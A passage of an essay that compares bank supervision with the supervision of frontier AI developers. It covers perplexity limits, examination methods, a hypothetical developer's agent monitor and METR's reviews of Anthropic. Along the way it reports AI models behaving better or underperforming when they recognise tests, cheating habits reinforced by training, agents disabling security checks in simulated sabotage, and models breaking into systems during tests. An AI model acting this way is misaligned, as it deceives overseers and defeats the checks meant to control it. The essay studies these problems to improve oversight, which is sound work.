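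Since Model X does badly on all three measures, its developer would have to isolate it from most of the network and stop it from sending code to other systems until an independent audit. The developer also couldn't give it more users or tools, and the restrictions couldn't ease without an independent evaluation. These are sensible precautions for a poorly tested agent that writes code for a company's products. An experienced examiner might have ordered them without calculating anything, but the calculation would give the examiner a reason that applies equally to the developer's rivals.

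Mehta expects companies to game the measures and proposes a remedy borrowed from Basel. Any trained evaluator would score autonomy and reach using published tables, developers would disclose both their own figure and the standard one, and outside auditors would check the scores. This should make the scores more consistent, but it wouldn't make them correct, because banks have decades of records on how often each kind of loan defaults, and nobody has similar records on how often a model with an autonomy score of 0.7 causes harm.

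### Tightening when progress speeds up

Banks lend more freely in a boom and build up losses that appear later. Since the 2008 crisis, the Basel rules have let regulators require extra capital during a boom, normally up to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, and release it in a downturn so that banks can keep lending. The usual warning sign is a high ratio of credit to GDP compared with its long-term trend. Regulators have to consider this measure, but they decide whether to act on it.

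Mehta proposes a similar buffer for AI. A Capability Surge Index would track how quickly total Effective Compute-at-Risk was rising at the most important developers over weeks to a few quarters. It would also include how quickly scores on standard tests of AI agents were rising, and whether any model had crossed a danger threshold officials had announced in advance. If the index rose quickly, officials would have to decide publicly whether to tighten controls across the industry. A single dangerous test result could trigger tighter controls at once.

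The relative scales are also a problem here, because the industry's most autonomous system always scores 1 for autonomy, however autonomous it becomes. Progress in autonomy at the frontier would therefore hardly affect the main part of the index, which would mostly follow computing power. The agent tests would have to make up for this.

Existing measures of AI progress differ on how much it has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and finds that the best score began growing about 90 percent faster in April 2024. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict text before the company trains them further. Since early 2026, this has been improving about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. The capabilities index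 didn't speed up nearly as much in 2026. An official could therefore justify either a drastic or a mild tightening, depending on which measure they chose.

Releasing the buffer also makes less sense in AI. A bank needs its extra capital to cover losses in a downturn, but existing AI models remain as dangerous as they were when progress slows. Mehta argues for relaxing the rules partly because a system that sometimes loosens is more likely to survive a change of government. That may be true, but officials should then relax only the requirements that exist because AI is progressing quickly, such as shorter gaps between reviews, and keep the restrictions on particular models.

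Another risk is that officials never use the buffer. The United States created its version of the banking buffer in 2013 and had not raised it above zero by 2025.

### OpenAI proposes a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by a much simpler shared measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

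The case for perplexity is that it reflects many abilities in one number and keeps falling long after models have nearly perfect scores on ordinary tests. Developers can also measure it after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, before they teach the model to act as an assistant or agent, so a supervisor could get a warning before the model is finished.

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on a private sample of the company's own code. GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. Pachocki expects important new abilities at losses of around 0.68 to 0.70. If the loss fell at the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026, about 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach that range roughly two and a half to four months after the November model. A supervisor that reviewed models once a year could miss that whole period.

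*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal, under which developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and wouldn't cross the first one until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

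Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. If one company's system divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other's into 160, the average losses per token are 1.00 and 0.81. The second model looks better only because its tokens are smaller. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple perplexity limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. A supervisor could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and giving every company the same secret text.

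### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December and published Anthropic's own losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main problem is that companies improve models after pretraining through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as solving problems or writing code. This can make a model much more capable without changing the loss. The table gives Kaplan's figures, which 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports in detail. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their losses can't be compared.

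| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a model with a high loss may be capable too.

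Work on open models gives a rough idea of how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that open models held to the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best open models do overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If this held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, because companies under a limit would put more effort into the later stages of training.

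Kaplan also argues that loss would be easy to game. A developer could change the last part of pretraining, or what it trains the model to predict, in ways that worsen the loss without harming the finished product. By contrast, a developer that wanted a worse score on a capability test would have to sell a worse product or lie about what its model can do.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that could never produce the letter Z. The model might be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter. An auditor would notice this at once, but subtler changes would be harder to classify. For example, training a model to predict several tokens at a time could also worsen its loss, but a company might have a good technical reason for doing so.

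Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. If a company accidentally rewards a model for cheating on a task, more reinforcement learning can strengthen the habit. In Anthropic's automated tests, larger models from the same generation misbehaved less. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the smallest), 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

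Those four scores are weak evidence. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to realise it was being tested, as Kaplan acknowledges, and may have behaved better for that reason. OpenAI, by contrast, has evidence that its models become harder to monitor as loss falls, because they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning.

Kaplan's first objection is the strongest, and it is enough to rule out perplexity as the only limit. But Pachocki also proposed limits based on other measurements, so their positions are closer than the exchange might suggest. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and check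 the figures for models that the public can't use.

A supervisor shouldn't simply adopt either company's preferred measure. Anthropic's capability index is its own version, and Anthropic tested Claude models with its best internal settings but OpenAI's models with public ones. That may be reasonable for research, but using the index for supervision would be much like letting a bank calculate its own risk weights. If the score will affect what companies can do, the supervisor should run the tests itself or hire someone to run them.

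The exchange also revealed a problem with laws that rely on training compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold in both the California and New York laws. Anthropic may still be covered because of a single larger model, but officials can't assume that a model below the threshold is behind the frontier. Mehta's first measure has the same problem. Even with the highest possible autonomy and a reach of 0.49, a model trained with 10^26 operations wouldn't reach the strictest tier. Mehta calls the input "effective" compute, which often means compute adjusted for better training methods, but the formula has no way to make that adjustment.

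### Why these numbers are weaker than a bank's accounts

A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital. If it invents a $5 million loan, it must also invent the money it lent, and an auditor can ask the supposed borrower whether the loan exists. Mehta admits that AI capability has no such accounting identity. Training compute comes closest, because an auditor can check it against the company's chips and electricity use. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second can do about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, so a company with no other chips couldn't have done more in that time. Although training compute is the easiest input to audit, it is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do.

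The risk from frontier AI has no market price either. Investors who think a bank is in trouble sell its shares or ask for more interest on its bonds, which gives supervisors a second estimate of the bank's risk. Anthropic now has a share price too, but it mostly reflects expected profits, and shareholders would bear only a small part of the harm if a model helped someone start an epidemic. Bank investors can be badly wrong, but they are trying to estimate something close to what the supervisor cares about.

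Tests of AI models also become less useful as the models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a well-known exam for language models, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 percent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 percent without cheating. A supervisor who had relied on this exam would have seen scores almost stop rising while models kept improving. Someone has to keep writing harder tests, and each replacement makes it more difficult to compare new models with old ones.

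Even a good test doesn't show how much more dangerous one model is than another. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that scores can usually rank models but can't measure the distance between them. Going from 40 to 50 percent on a hacking test might make little difference, while going from 50 to 60 might let a model finish an attack by itself. A bank with $4 million of capital can absorb twice the loss of a bank with $2 million, but nobody can say that a model with a robustness score of 0.8 is twice as safe as one with 0.4, so formulas that multiply such scores look more precise than they are.

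Finally, some models behave differently when they recognise a test. They may avoid bad behaviour they would show in ordinary use, or do worse than they could on a test of dangerous skills. Bank supervisors have little experience with this problem, because a mortgage performs the same whether or not an examiner reads the file. The problem affects the Alignment Robustness Score most, since a model that recognised the standard tests could get a high score without being reliable elsewhere. Supervisors can compare test results with records of ordinary use, but the comparison gets harder as models get better at telling tests from ordinary use.

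### Whether a poor measure is better than none

Mehta raises the objection that the whole framework might look rigorous and reassure people without making anything safer. Its measures are estimates built on other estimates, AI may change too quickly for supervisors to interpret them, and the proposed host agency currently has little interest in enforcement.

This can happen even in banking, where the measures are much better. Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital looked sound while the bank was in serious trouble. Tarullo quotes the Basel Committee's review of the 2023 failures, which warned that fixed rules can give "false comfort" to supervisors and the public. The review added that rules can discourage supervisors from intervening until a bank crosses a formal threshold, when it may be too late.

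Mehta replies that the proposal borrows the function of Basel's tools, not their exact form, and that the measures aren't ready to use. A pilot would test them in exercises that simulate events such as a theft by an employee or a jump in capabilities at several companies at once, and measures that failed would be corrected or abandoned.

This is a good answer for a pilot. It is less convincing for what comes afterwards, because Mehta also hopes that later laws will build on the pilot's definitions. Provisional numbers can last a long time. The Basel Committee set its minimum capital ratio at 8 percent in 1988, and it is still 8 percent, although the committee has added buffers on top and changed what counts as capital. An autonomy threshold chosen for an exercise could similarly end up in a statute.

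Without a shared measure, examiners would have to argue from scratch each time they thought a model was risky, usually against a company that knew more about the model than they did. They would also struggle to show that they treated rivals alike, or to notice that several companies were speeding up at once. Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit for similar reasons, despite its faults. They think a reasonable third party could run it, that people would notice serious cheating, and that it is easier to improve an imperfect standard than to start without one. They concede that it might distract from better proposals, but think this is probably the smaller problem.

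Whether a poor measure is worth using depends on what happens when a company gets a good score. If passing entitles the company to release a model, a poor measure may be worse than none, because the company will work to raise its score and officials will find it hard to object to the release. If a bad score leads to closer inspection but a good one earns nothing, gaming does much less damage. A company might still hide a problem for a while, but its good score wouldn't limit the supervisor's freedom to look for it.

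Until the 1980s, according to Tarullo, US agencies used minimum capital ratios only as guidelines. When a bank fell below one, supervisors took notice and used their judgement about what to do. They could also act against a bank that met the guideline but held unusually risky assets. The agencies adopted the first binding capital rule, a very simple one, in 1985, more than 120 years after federal supervision began.

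AI supervisors couldn't wait that long, but they could start the same way. They could require each developer to report its models' loss on a shared text, its finished models' scores on tests the supervisor runs, and the amount and independence of its safety testing. Examiners would visit the company within days of a sudden change in any of these. This would produce false alarms, and with only a few developers it might take years to learn which numbers are useful warnings. Until then, legislators should be reluctant to write any of them into law as a definition of safety.

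## Carrying out an examination

Most bank examinations happen on a regular schedule rather than in response to a sudden warning. Federal law requires an agency to examine each insured bank in full at least every 12 months. The interval can be up to 18 months for a bank with less than $3 billion in assets, plenty of capital, good ratings and no formal order against it. State and federal examiners can take turns examining state-chartered banks.

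### From the request list to the follow-up

A few weeks before visiting a bank with, say, $2 billion in assets, examiners read its quarterly financial reports, decide what looks risky and send a request list. They typically ask for details of every loan, including its size, the bank's own grade for it and any missed payments. They also ask for board minutes, internal audit reports and forecasts of how much cash the bank will need.

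Examiners don't have time to read every loan file, so they pick the largest loans, the newest ones and those already in trouble, and often add some at random. In each file they check the borrower's accounts, the value of the collateral and who approved the loan. Then they grade the loan themselves. A loan is "substandard" if it has a clear weakness that could lead to a loss, "doubtful" if full repayment is very unlikely, and a "loss" if the bank should stop counting it as an asset.

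Suppose the bank graded 100 of the sampled loans as sound, but examiners think 8 of them are substandard. Those 8 loans may be too small to threaten the bank, but they cast doubt on its grades for thousands of others. The examiners would read more files and find out who is supposed to check the grades.

Interviews help examiners compare the bank's written policies with what its staff do. An examiner might ask the head of risk why the bank made a loan that exceeded its own limit, then ask the loan officer the same question separately. At the end of the examination, the examiners meet with managers to present their main conclusions, and the managers can correct factual mistakes. The agency then sends the bank's directors a report with ratings and findings.

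A matter requiring attention is a finding that management must correct, though it isn't a legal order. It describes the fault and its cause, and the bank has to agree on what it will change and by when. Examiners return later to check that the bank has made the change and that it works. If the bank hasn't, they can lower its rating or start formal enforcement.

Each of the largest banks has a dedicated team of supervisors that works all year. The team writes an annual plan, reads many of the same risk reports as the bank's managers, and carries out several narrow examinations instead of one broad one. Some of these are horizontal examinations, which cover several banks at once. If seven banks assume that office buildings could lose 30 percent of their value in a recession and the eighth assumes 10 percent, the eighth has to justify its figure. A team that saw only the eighth bank might have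 accepted it.

### What a bad grade costs

Examiners give each US bank a confidential CAMELS rating, grading six subjects from 1 (best) to 5: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also give an overall grade, which isn't an average of the six. Management counts for a lot, so a bank with plenty of capital but poor managers can still get a 3. The agencies regard a bank with an overall grade of 4 or 5 as a problem bank.

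A downgrade costs a bank money directly. Under the FDIC's 2023 schedule, a small bank with an overall grade of 1 or 2 pays annual insurance premiums of 5 to 18 cents per $100 of assets minus capital, before some adjustments. A bank with a 4 or 5 pays 18 to 32 cents. If the $2 billion bank has $200 million in capital, moving from 6 cents to 18 cents would raise its yearly premium from about $1.1 million to $3.2 million.

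The indirect effects can be larger. A bank rated 3 goes back to yearly examinations and may have trouble getting permission for a merger or a new branch. Its parent company can also lose its "well managed" status, which it needs to enter certain businesses freely.

The Federal Reserve grades holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets differently. Since 2019 it has graded their capital, their liquidity, and their governance and controls. The four possible grades are Broadly Meets Expectations, Conditionally Meets Expectations, Deficient-1 and Deficient-2. There is no overall grade, but until November 2025 a company with even one deficient grade lost its well-managed status.

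### Fewer findings and easier grades

In November 2025 the Federal Reserve relaxed that rule. A large company now keeps its well-managed status with one Deficient-1 rating, and loses it only if it has two or more Deficient-1 ratings or any Deficient-2 rating.

Bowman justified the change by arguing that the old grades didn't match the banks' condition. In the first half of 2024, about two-thirds of these companies had an unsatisfactory rating, although the great majority met expectations for capital and liquidity. If most of an industry is rated unsatisfactory while its finances are sound, either its managers are unusually bad or the rating has become largely uninformative.

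Critics, including Barr, think weak management often comes before financial trouble. The case of Silicon Valley Bank counts against the reform. In August 2022, the bank's parent company received satisfactory grades for capital and liquidity and a Deficient-1 for governance and controls. Under the new rule, the parent would have counted as well managed seven months before the bank failed.

In October 2025, the FDIC and the OCC proposed limiting findings, alongside their narrower definition of unsafe practices. Under the proposal, examiners could issue a matter requiring attention only for a violation of banking law or for a practice that they could reasonably expect to cause material harm to the bank's finances. They could mention smaller problems, but the bank wouldn't have to fix them. The agencies also said they would normally lower an overall grade to worse than 2 only if the bank had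 a finding that met the new standard or was facing enforcement.

The proposal would stop examiners from spending a month on missing paperwork and give banks a clearer idea of what they can be punished for. However, an examiner who finds that nobody checks a bank's loan grades may not yet be able to show that the grades are wrong. Fixing the problem would be cheapest at that stage, but the proposal would require the examiner to predict the damage first.

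The Federal Reserve is moving the same way. *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (Bowman, 2026) describes a year-long shift in supervisory focus towards material financial risk and the problems that cause banks to fail. In April 2026, the three agencies said that their guidance on how banks should check models doesn't apply to generative AI or AI agents. Bowman says supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its purpose, and expects banks to rely on their other risk controls for these systems.

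An AI supervisor would have more reason than a bank supervisor to keep findings about management in its examinations. A poorly governed bank may still have ample capital, which protects depositors while managers fix the problems, but the public has no comparable protection from a developer whose staff don't know which of their models are running.

### Whether examinations make banks safer

The effect of examinations is hard to measure because supervisors pay most attention to the banks that worry them. Comparing closely supervised banks with others could therefore make supervision look harmful, much as hospitals look harmful when their patients are compared with healthy people. Economists have looked for cases where the amount of supervision changed for reasons other than concern about a bank.

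John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied the effect of reduced supervision on savings and loan institutions. In 1983 the regional office that supervised these institutions in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. About three-quarters of its supervisory staff didn't go with it, and the number of examinations fell. Kandrac and Schlusche compared institutions in the region with those elsewhere, before and after the move. Those in the region took more risk and grew faster, and their failures cost more.

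This is good evidence that examiners restrain risk, because the office didn't move in response to anything the institutions had done. But the size of the effect may differ at other times, because Congress had just given savings institutions new freedom to invest, and much of the region was heading for an oil and property bust.

Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) studied more ordinary conditions, using records of how supervisors spent their hours. The Federal Reserve has twelve districts, and the largest banks in each get extra attention from supervisors. A bank that ranks fourth in one district might rank fifteenth in another, where similar-sized banks are more common. Hirtle and colleagues matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and suffered less in downturns, but didn't grow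 more slowly or earn less.

That result is encouraging because it suggests that supervision didn't simply make banks smaller. But it only shows the value of extra supervisory hours at banks that already had supervisors. Marcelo Rezende and Jason Wu studied the frequency of examinations by comparing banks on either side of the asset limit for less frequent examinations. Banks examined more often had fewer loan losses and higher profits.

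Other research is less favorable. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) compared state and federal examiners, who take turns at many banks. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners, so some of the gap must come from the examiner and not the bank. Beyhaghi and co-authors (2026) found that examiners also grade more leniently in booms, when many of the bad loans are being made. Tarullo notes that the supervisory failings behind the 2023 bank collapses lasted several years, under agency leaders appointed by presidents of both parties, though he warns against judging the whole system by three failures.

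The studies support examinations as a way to reduce ordinary bad lending. They provide much less evidence about rare disasters, which AI supervisors would mostly be trying to prevent. Nobody could repeat these studies with only five AI developers, so a supervisor might work well for ten years without anyone being able to prove it.

### Examining a hypothetical developer

Suppose a developer called Halden uses its newest, unreleased model to write code and run experiments. Its AI agents complete 10 million tasks a month inside the company. Halden promises in its safety framework that an automated monitor checks every task and that a person looks at anything suspicious within a day. The supervisor has set aside six weeks in its annual plan to find out whether this is true.

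The request list would start with every model in use inside the company and the date most employees got access to it. Examiners would also ask for the test results behind each decision to allow internal use, a month of monitoring alerts, all incident files and a list of any systems the monitor doesn't cover.

Asking for files can itself uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. The company found three. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. METR had not accused the company of missing anything.

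**Sampling.** Halden's examiners could draw 300 of the month's tasks at random and check whether the monitor had reviewed each one. If it had skipped 1 percent of all tasks, the chance of finding at least one skipped task would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If it had skipped one in 100,000, the chance would be 0.3 percent.

A random sample is useful for finding common lapses but nearly useless for finding rare ones. After the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known cases and no others as serious. If each case took up one transcript, a random sample of 10,000 would have had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of including any of them. Examiners would have to search for rare events by computer and test the search by hiding known examples in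 the files.

Examiners should also test each safeguard with something it should stop. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to block certain requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the disclosure, notes that the company consequently became less confident about its protection against known chemical and biological weapons. If examiners had sent a few test requests through every product each quarter, they might have found the gap within three months.

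**Interviews.** The most useful people to interview at Halden may be fairly junior. Examiners should talk to the engineer who maintains the monitor, whoever responds to its alerts at night, and a researcher who uses the new model all day. They should also find someone who opposed adopting the model. Then they can ask the executive who approved it what that person's objection was, since an executive who can't remember may not have considered it carefully.

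Interviews are much less reliable for measurement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff who answered informal polls in October said, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR thought the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Both could be true, since a researcher who writes code faster still has to wait for experiments to finish. But an examiner who relied on the polls would have badly misjudged the company's progress.

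Halden has told its board that the monitor catches 95 percent of simulated sabotage. Examiners could test this claim by writing 100 new attempts, such as an agent quietly disabling a security check, and running them in a copy of Halden's systems. Suppose the monitor catches 84. If it really caught 95 percent of attempts like these, it would catch 84 or fewer in less than one in 20,000 such tests. Halden could still argue that the examiners' attempts were harder than its own, so the examiners should record how they chose them.

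**The finding.** A written finding might look like this:

> Halden says its monitor reviews all internal agent tasks, but the monitor had not reviewed 9 of the 300 tasks we sampled from March. All 9 came from a research cluster that the infrastructure team exempted in January without telling the safety team. The monitor also caught 84 of our 100 simulated attacks, compared with the 95 percent that Halden reported to its board. By 30 June, Halden must monitor the cluster, review the tasks the monitor missed and give the board the new result. Until then, agents on the cluster may not use credentials that give access to model weights.

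Nine tasks out of 300 is 3 percent, which would be 300,000 tasks over the month, though the true figure could reasonably be from about 140,000 to 560,000. The lapse is plausible, since Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources among the problems Anthropic disclosed in August.

A finding should also distinguish a false claim from one that the company hasn't supported. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. But METR thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, because the company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It recommended that Anthropic use a larger sample and offer more detailed answers,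 a recommendation about as specific as a good matter requiring attention.

Halden's grade could follow the bank model, with separate marks for testing, security, monitoring, incident response and management. Because examiners differ in strictness, a second team should review the marks before the company sees them. A bad mark should also have consequences that matter to a developer. For example, a company with poor monitoring might need approval before giving a new model to all its staff, while one with a good mark could simply notify the supervisor.

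If the supervisor ran the same 100 attacks at Halden's rivals, it would be conducting a horizontal examination. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did something similar, assessing the risk of AI agents operating without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part voluntarily. A company with something to hide could have declined, which is a good reason to make participation compulsory.

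### Checking the company or testing the model

Bank supervisors mostly examine how a bank manages risk. They look at who can approve a loan, who checks that decision and what happens when someone breaks a limit. They read individual loan files to see whether these controls work, but the bank remains responsible for its own lending. An AI supervisor could review how a developer tests its models and repeat a test when the result was surprising.

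Findings about a company's management apply to models it hasn't built yet. Testing one model reveals little about its successor, which may arrive two months later, but a safety team that can't delay a release now probably still won't be able to when the successor is ready. Examining management also requires less computing power and fewer technical experts, who are scarce.

However, a company can follow a sensible procedure and still end up with a dangerous model. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is somewhat premature, because they don't make standard claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good test score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the test. An examiner could therefore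 confirm that a company ran every test in its framework and still learn very little about how dangerous its model is.

Testing the model directly doesn't solve this, since the supervisor would have to use the same immature science. An outside assessment can also include little direct testing. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it had access to the model for ten business days but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a small number of its own tests.

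A supervisor should directly test claims that have a definite answer, such as that a monitor catches planted attacks or that a filter blocks a known request. For broader claims, such as that a model has no hidden aims, it makes more sense to examine how the company reached its conclusion and what would change its mind. If a wrong answer could be catastrophic, the supervisor may also have to restrict the model without being able to show that it is dangerous.

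### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the closest real example of an AI examination, though its access has varied a lot. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR 2025) states that the company showed METR drafts with and without redactions. For a March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR again saw passages that the public couldn't, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions (METR 2026).

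METR's review, published on 20 October 2026, was more limited. It covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document from August. That section sets out a chain of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from some kinds of misalignment.

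*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

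Their reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement, because if a model is safe because it can't do much harm, that safety will disappear as models improve, and the company will need safeguards that work. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples, omitted from the public version, that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A bank examiner who learned that would inspect the monitoring. The risk report describes how Anthropic's monitors work and how the company tests them, so an examiner with legal powers could have asked for the underlying results, questioned the staff and run new tests. If the monitoring was weak, the examiner could have required Anthropic to improve it by a certain date. Jurkovic and colleagues could only write down their concern. But even an examiner with legal powers couldn't have learned from Anthropic how to rule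 out misalignment, because Anthropic didn't know how.

METR already has better access than it had for that review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). That is less than half the size of one of the Federal Reserve's teams in 2014. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

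Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR fails on independence, staffing and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that such ties would disqualify many accountants from an audit, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. The criticism about authority seems right. The one about independence is harder to assess, because METR has repeatedly and publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence. But friends can disagree about evidence and still avoid the most damaging conclusions, and an outsider can't tell how often that happens.

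In November METR published a much deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, according to Brinsa, METR received test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and interviewed researchers. METR got better access than it had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as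 fast. Readers can't check much of the basis for this estimate because of the redactions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also concluded that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic sets that threshold in its own safety framework and had changed it since its previous risk report.

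Bank supervision is also mostly secret, so the redactions don't by themselves make METR's work worse than an examination. A bank examiner's conclusions can have consequences even if the public never reads them. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so it depends much more on publicity, but Anthropic controls much of what METR can publish.

One sentence in the August report shows what more authority could change. According to Brinsa, Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An examiner could have required Anthropic to publish the range.

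## Keeping pace when risk grows between examinations

Even an examination done on schedule describes a company only as it was while the examiners were there. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco examined Silicon Valley Bank as often as required between January 2018 and March 2023, according to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General. Yet the bank failed two days after announcing that it needed more capital.

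### Silicon Valley Bank, 2018 to 2023

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invested in them. At the start of 2018 it had just over $50 billion in assets. That July the Federal Reserve raised the asset threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision for Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years.

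In March 2019 examiners warned that the bank relied on a narrow group of customers who might withdraw large sums at short notice. They issued a matter requiring attention about how it managed liquidity, but rated its liquidity 1, the best grade, because it had many sources of cash.

When the pandemic began in 2020, the Federal Reserve paused on-site examinations of regional banks. It considered Silicon Valley Bank low risk because technology companies were suffering less than hotels and restaurants, and it cancelled five planned examinations. The bank's assets reached $113 billion by the end of the year. Supervisors spent 6,872 hours on the bank that year, down from 7,919 in 2019, when it was much smaller.

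Investors were pouring money into start-ups, which deposited it at the bank. The bank put much of it into long-term government bonds and mortgage securities. By December 2021 it had $208.6 billion in assets, about four times what it had at the start of 2018. A year later, 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45 percent across the industry.

A new team responsible for large banks took over in mid-2021. In November it sent the bank six findings about liquidity. It also considered lowering the bank's grades, but waited to gather more evidence and didn't lower them until 17 August 2022. The team reached full strength only that month.

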